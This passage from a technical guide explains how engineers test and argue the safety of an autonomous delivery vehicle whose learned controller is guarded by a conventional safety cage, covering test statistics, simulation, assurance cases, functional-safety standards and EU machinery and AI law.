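Engineers can calculate how much failure-free testing a claim needs with the same kind of calculation as for perception tests. The table gives the amount needed for 95% confidence in each of four claims about the delivery vehicle, and how long a fleet of 100 vehicles would take to complete it if each drove 10 hours a day.

| Claim | Testing without a failure | Fleet time |
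|---|---|---|
| Cage fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands | 299 demands | – |
| Controller issues fewer than 1 dangerous command per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 3 days |
| Vehicle causes harm less than once in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 300 days |
| Vehicle causes harm less than once in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 82 years |

Testing the first two claims separately and multiplying the results takes much less work, 3,000 hours and 299 demands instead of 300,000 hours, but only if engineers can create the demands artificially and show that they resemble the ones this controller produces. Collecting the demands on the road would save almost no time, because if the controller produces one every 1,000 hours, collecting 299 takes 299,000 hours. Littlewood and Rushby consider it feasible to demonstrate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 per demand by random testing, provided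 that test cases occur with the same probabilities as in operation and that engineers can reliably tell whether the system responded correctly.

Fault injection is the quickest way to create demands on the cage. Engineers blur the camera image, delay a message, cut the power to a computer or replace the controller's command with full acceleration, and check whether the cage still stops the vehicle. They can do this thousands of times and find out whether a particular fault disables both the controller and the cage. The result is the probability that the cage works if the fault occurs. The tests don't measure how often the fault occurs, and they can't cover faults that nobody thought of. A command replaced with full acceleration is also an easy case for the cage, but it is difficult for the cage to respond when the controller drives normally towards a person whom both the controller's camera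 and the distance sensor have missed.

Simulated scenarios can include these subtler errors because the real controller drives the simulated vehicle. Engineers can also run the same scene with and without the cage, as Terrosi and colleagues did, which is impossible on the road. To study rare events, engineers can simulate a dangerous scene far more often than it would happen and then correct for its true frequency. Suppose the cage fails in 20 of 1,000 simulated scenes in which somebody steps out from behind a van. If the vehicle encounters such a scene once in 10,000 hours, this failure occurs about once in 500,000 hours. If the scene is actually twice as frequent as assumed, the failure is too.

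The simulator may also model the cage incorrectly, for instance if the simulated distance sensor never reacts to spray. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want engineers to justify the purpose of each simulation and to establish confidence in the modelled behaviour and the simulation software. They also recommend making tests as repeatable as possible. If engineers have to change the vehicle's software to run it in the simulator, they must show that the results still apply to the original. Engineers can check the simulator by reproducing interventions recorded on the road and seeing whether the simulated cage acts at the same moment.

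Field monitoring uses real traffic, so it is the best source for false-alarm rates and for the frequencies that simulations need. A manufacturer can start by installing the cage without connecting it to the brakes and recording when it would have acted. After 3,000 hours with a safety driver, the manufacturer would have a good estimate of how often the cage would brake for spray or parked cars, but hardly any evidence about collisions. Once the cage is connected, each intervention changes what happens next, so engineers have to replay the recording in a simulator to judge whether the vehicle would have hit someone without the cage. Dangerous situations that the cage misses are even harder to count, because most of them end without a crash and trigger no alarm.

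Monitoring also reveals hazards that the cage was never meant to detect. NHTSA identified many reports of Waymo's driverless cars passing stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. A distance-based cage would not be triggered in such a case, because the lane ahead is empty until a child runs into it. Waymo filed a recall in December 2025, and NHTSA has opened a recall query to investigate whether the recall was adequate.

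## Showing assessors and regulators that it is safe enough

The assessor who decides whether the delivery vehicle may go into use usually did not help build it. The manufacturer can hand over the hazard analysis, the design of the cage and thousands of test results, but someone still has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. An assurance case contains that explanation. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, use the definition in the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which describes an assurance case as an auditable argument with a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom and explicit assumptions. Each reasoning step derives a claim from narrower claims below it, and is valid only if its assumptions are true. If the top claim is about safety, engineers often call the document a safety case.

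### An assurance case for the delivery vehicle

The top claim might be that the vehicle is acceptably safe when it delivers parcels at up to 10 m/s on the dry streets of one town. The table sketches the next level of the argument, again with illustrative figures.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions to check while driving |
|---|---|---|
| The learned controller issues fewer than one dangerous command per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours of test driving without one | The street is dry and inside the town, and the software is the tested version |
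| The cage fails on fewer than 1 in 100 of these commands | 299 simulated demands from this controller without a failure | The distance sensor works, and the brakes deliver 5 m/s² after 0.3 s |
| The learned controller can't disable the cage | Circuit diagrams and fault-injection tests | The cage regularly signals that it is working |
| Other safety functions control the hazards that the cage can't, such as swerving | Hazard analysis and tests of those functions | The side and rear sensors work |

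Together, the first two claims imply fewer than one frontal collision per 100,000 hours. But if the tests support each claim with 95% confidence, the confidence that both are true may be only 90%. To be 95% confident in both, the engineers need 97.5% confidence in each, which takes about 3,700 hours and 368 demands.

An assessor can now challenge individual steps. For example, an assessor who knows that the cage misses some people lying in the road will ask how many of the simulated demands involved someone lying in the road. If none did, the second claim fails, however many demands the engineers simulated.

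The assumptions behind a safety argument matter as much as test results. Adler and Klaes describe a component that detects workers with an infrared camera, which works only if body heat is visible through their clothes. The manufacturer may therefore have to restrict what people wear on the site. The component's supplier knows this assumption, but only the operator can enforce it. Adler and Klaes therefore want suppliers to provide their own assurance cases, which the manufacturer can connect by matching what one component guarantees with what another requires. Conditional safety certificates use the same idea while the machine is running.

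Engineers can also attach a safety performance indicator to a claim, to measure after release whether the claim still holds. If the claim is that the delivery fleet receives at most one dangerous command per 1,000 hours, engineers would expect no more than about three in 3,000 hours. Eight or more would occur only about 1% of the time if the claim were true, so a manufacturer that sees that many should stop relying on the claim and investigate.

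### Two tests of "sufficient"

Most assurance cases for learned components sooner or later contain a claim that something is "sufficiently" safe. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets in Assurance Cases*, replace this word with two claims, and argue each separately:

- The risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
- The component meets a quantitative safety target.

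Neither claim is enough by itself. If the best available network misses one pedestrian in 200 and another year of work would hardly improve it, the manufacturer has done what is practicable, but the network may still be far too dangerous for the job. If the network already meets its target but a week's work would halve the remaining misses, a manufacturer that only had to meet the target could skip that work.

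The two claims also need different evidence. Work on the training data and network design supports the first claim because it reduces failures, while testing supports the second because it measures how many failures remain. Both claims depend on a correct specification and on what happens in operation, where the vehicle might meet conditions that the tests didn't cover. The stop-sign calculation, which allows for wrong labels and driving abroad, is a worked example of the second claim.

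Adler and Klaes (also spelled Kläs) put two steps before these claims. The manufacturer must first show that it avoids learned models as far as reasonably practicable, and then that it has limited the consequences of their failures, for example with plausibility checks. A safety cage belongs in the second step. This order seems right, because a manufacturer that can replace a learned distance estimate with a distance sensor has one fewer network to show is safe.

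### The disagreement with AMLAS

A better-known method is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which combines a development process with ready-made patterns for the safety argument. It divides a claim about sufficient safety into claims about sufficiently good training data, a sufficiently correct model and so on. Wolny and colleagues report that Kläs and his co-authors found, when applying AMLAS, that these claims depend on one another. How good the data must be depends on how correct the model has to be, so an assessor can't settle the claims one at a time. In an article for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, Adler and Kläs add that AMLAS leaves open what "sufficiently safe" means for an AI system.

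The critics have an interest in the outcome, since Adler also co-wrote the paper by Wolny and colleagues. Their point is still good, but AMLAS remains useful for organising the collection of evidence, while the two claims determine when there is enough of it. Adler and Klaes were examining whether their structure could be a special case of AMLAS, and according to the KAN article, the LOPAAS project combines the two approaches.

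What counts as "reasonably practicable" also remains a matter of judgement. Two engineers may disagree about whether another 10,000 labelled images are worth the money, and few studies could settle the disagreement.

### Whether assurance cases work

Researchers recommend assurance cases much more confidently than the evidence justifies. Wolny and colleagues see a consensus that assurance cases are the state of the art for AI and autonomous systems, but acknowledge that empirical evidence of their value is weak. They point out that the evidence is also weak for many other software engineering methods, because meaningful experiments take a lot of work and money. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which proposes the method for the most capable general-purpose AI models, also finds little evidence that it works. It cites a survey in which practitioners mostly considered safety cases effective,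 and critics who think they give a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review.

Practitioners' opinions are weak evidence that safety cases make systems safer. An engineer who has spent a year on a safety case for a vehicle that then has no accidents will probably credit the safety case, but the vehicle might have been just as safe without it.

Adler and Klaes discussed their proposal in a workshop with people from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies. The participants raised several practical problems:

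- Different auditors may reach different verdicts on the same case, and there are no agreed criteria for accepting one.
- Suppliers may not want to reveal the designs that an assessor needs to see.
- Few people know enough about both safety engineering and data science to write or audit a case.
- A checklist needs less thought, so it can be faster and cheaper.

Calculating confidence doesn't solve the first problem. Adler and Klaes cite a review of methods for calculating confidence in an assurance argument. The review found no plausible justification for basing decisions about critical systems on any of them. The 90% calculated above therefore accounts only for chance in the two tests, not for the possibility that the engineers overlooked a hazard.

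Wolny and colleagues propose building a public example of an autonomous machine, to which anyone could add counterarguments. They also want manufacturers to introduce machines in stages, as robotaxi companies do, starting with a few under human supervision and adding more as field data strengthens the safety argument. Staged introduction is the more useful proposal while nobody knows how well assurance cases work, because it limits the harm if the argument is wrong.

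### What the standards require

Until recently, engineers had no functional-safety standard to follow for learned components. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, notes that mature standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance, and manufacturers can't be certified for following it. Its scope includes AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop one, and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, as a safety cage does.

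The full text is also available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition. It sorts each use of AI in two ways. The usage level, from A to D, depends on how much the AI can affect a safety function. The technology class depends on the available methods:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the AI using existing functional-safety standards.
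- Class II: they need additional methods, which they can identify.
- Class III: no known methods are adequate.

Deep-learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III. The table gives a plausible reading of the usage levels for parts the delivery vehicle might have. (Level B covers AI that engineers use only during development.)

| Part of the vehicle | Usage level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
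| Learned pedestrian detector that triggers the emergency brake | A1 | It makes decisions within a safety function |
| Learned model that diagnoses faults in the distance sensor | A2 | It supports a safety function but makes no decisions |
| Learned risk estimator that can only lower the speed limit | C | It reduces risk further, but the vehicle is acceptably safe without it |
| Learned controller behind the cage | C or D | It can't interfere with the cage, but it affects how often the cage must act |

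The last row matters most for safety cages. At level D, the AI has no effect on the safety function because engineers have separated the two, for instance with a hypervisor. Existing risk-reduction concepts then apply whatever the technology class, and the AI may continue learning during operation. At level C, the AI has an indirect effect. The example in the text is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, which every learned controller does to its cage. According to the report, there are no known adequate methods for a controller that is at level C and in Class III.

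The report is probably meant to place a well-separated controller at level D, since it would otherwise be of little use for many of the systems it covers. But Terrosi and colleagues found that retraining a controller can make an unchanged monitor less effective, which supports level C. A manufacturer that claims level D should therefore still test the controller and the cage together.

In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of the research institute of the German accident insurers, criticised a draft of the scheme because its classes depend only on compliance with functional-safety standards, which hardly address AI, and ignore the features of the technology itself. They also noted that the usage levels don't consider how dangerous the whole machine is. The published version has the same basic structure, so a slow parcel robot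 and a heavy lorry can receive the same classification, and engineers need the ordinary risk assessment to distinguish how dangerous they are.

A three-part technical specification, TS 22440, is due to succeed the report. The guidance in its second part also covers conventional safety functions around a system that uses AI, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains worked examples and was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

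Three other documents rely more heavily on assurance cases. Wolny and colleagues describe them as follows:

- VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a German application rule, covers AI and autonomous systems in all industries. It separates the safety of the whole solution, the product and the technical functions, and treats the assurance case as a core concept.
- ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. The safety case is its key deliverable, and it describes properties of AI systems that engineers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains.
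- UL 4600 focuses on autonomous road vehicles. It helps an assessor judge whether a safety case is reasonably complete and well formed, and the case can include compliance with standards such as ISO 26262.

TR 5469 mentions an assurance case as one way to present the overall argument for accepting an AI system, so Wolny and colleagues overstate slightly when they say it doesn't consider safety cases. They are right that machinery makers rarely write safety cases. They also warn that following the guidance in these documents hardly guarantees a strong argument, or one that an assessor will accept.

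### European law on machinery

Road vehicles have their own approval law in the European Union, so the machinery rules would apply to a version of the delivery vehicle that carries goods around a factory site. From 20 January 2027, its manufacturer has to comply with the new Machinery Regulation. Wolny and colleagues explain that the regulation avoids the term "artificial intelligence" and refers to "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. They take this to mean systems that continue learning in use. Safety components of this kind need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. A network whose weights no longer change after training doesn't fall under that wording, but it may still need such an assessment, for example if it detects people for a protective device and no harmonised standard exists. (A harmonised standard is one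 that gives manufacturers a presumption of compliance with the law.)

The AI Act adds duties such as risk management, data quality and human oversight for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

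Machinery is treated differently because the Omnibus moved it to a part of the Act under which most of the duties don't apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, concludes that in principle a manufacturer won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

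The Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months before the new AI requirements do. Manufacturers still have to assess their risks during that time. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers without a harmonised standard to base the assessment on current technical standards and to take the state of science and technology into account. For a learned component, an assurance case is a sensible way to document the assessment, although the law doesn't require one.

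### Whether a caged controller is a safety component

AI in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component (or itself the regulated product) and the law requires an independent assessment. The Omnibus changed what counts as a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI that only serves purposes such as convenience, automation or better performance doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

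A learned pedestrian detector that triggers the brake is clearly a safety component. The learned controller's purpose is to drive, so it qualifies only if its failure endangers someone. The Omnibus contains no rule about cages. A manufacturer could argue that a controller failure only makes the cage stop the vehicle. An authority could reply that the cage is necessary because the controller is dangerous by itself.

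The sensible test is whether the cage covers every hazard that the controller can cause. The delivery vehicle's cage doesn't, because it can't prevent the vehicle from swerving into someone alongside and it misses some people lying on the ground. So the vehicle's controller probably counts as a safety component, unless other conventional safety functions cover those hazards. The case for the exemption would be much stronger for a robot arm inside a locked enclosure that cuts the power when the door opens. A manufacturer that wants the exemption therefore needs the same evidence as for the assurance case. It must also meet the ordinary requirements for the cage, which is a safety component under machinery law even though it contains no AI.

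### Whether a learned component may count towards safety

Engineers give a component safety credit when they count its risk reduction in the safety argument. They agree that a simple, verified cage can receive this credit, but they disagree about learned components, such as a risk estimator that slows the vehicle near a bus stop.

One objection to relying on a learned estimator in the safety argument is that it fails too often. Adler and Klaes note that a SIL 4 safety function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, while learned models for common classification tasks typically get between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases wrong. Even the best of these fail ten times too often. The estimator may also fail in the same situations as the learned controller, and a manufacturer that relies on it has to repeat the tests after every retraining.

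Supporters of credit reply that simple layers often make a machine needlessly slow. Adler and Klaes warn that if learned safety functions can't get approval, machines that would be safer overall may never reach the market. They also question the comparison with conventional software. The probability targets for safety integrity levels apply only to random hardware faults, and the standards don't state how effective their measures against software faults must be. So nobody has shown that a typical SIL 4 program fails less than once in 10,000 demands. This is a fair point about large programs, but it is much weaker for a cage that compares a distance with a threshold, because an engineer can check such a cage completely.

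Engineers could in principle claim partial credit for a learned estimator. Suppose the controller and the cage together allow one collision in 100,000 hours, and the estimator would prevent half of these collisions by slowing the vehicle earlier. The rate would then fall to one collision in 200,000 hours. To show with 95% confidence that the estimator prevents at least half, engineers need to test it in five situations where the controller and the cage would both fail, and it must succeed in all five. An estimator that prevented only half would do this about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If the cage fails on 1 in 100 dangerous commands, finding five such situations takes about 500 dangerous commands in simulation. Showing that the estimator prevents at least nine in ten would take 29 situations, or about 2,900 commands.

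These numbers can be obtained, so refusing to give any credit seems too strict. Kläs and colleagues already do something similar in the stop-sign example, where they credit the monitor for the failures it detects. But the result is only as good as the simulated situations, and it doesn't cover failures that the simulator can't reproduce.

If the estimator can only lower a speed limit that is already safe, the manufacturer doesn't need the credit. An estimator that can also raise the limit needs more than modest credit. It must have the integrity of a safety function, which current methods can't demonstrate for a deep network.
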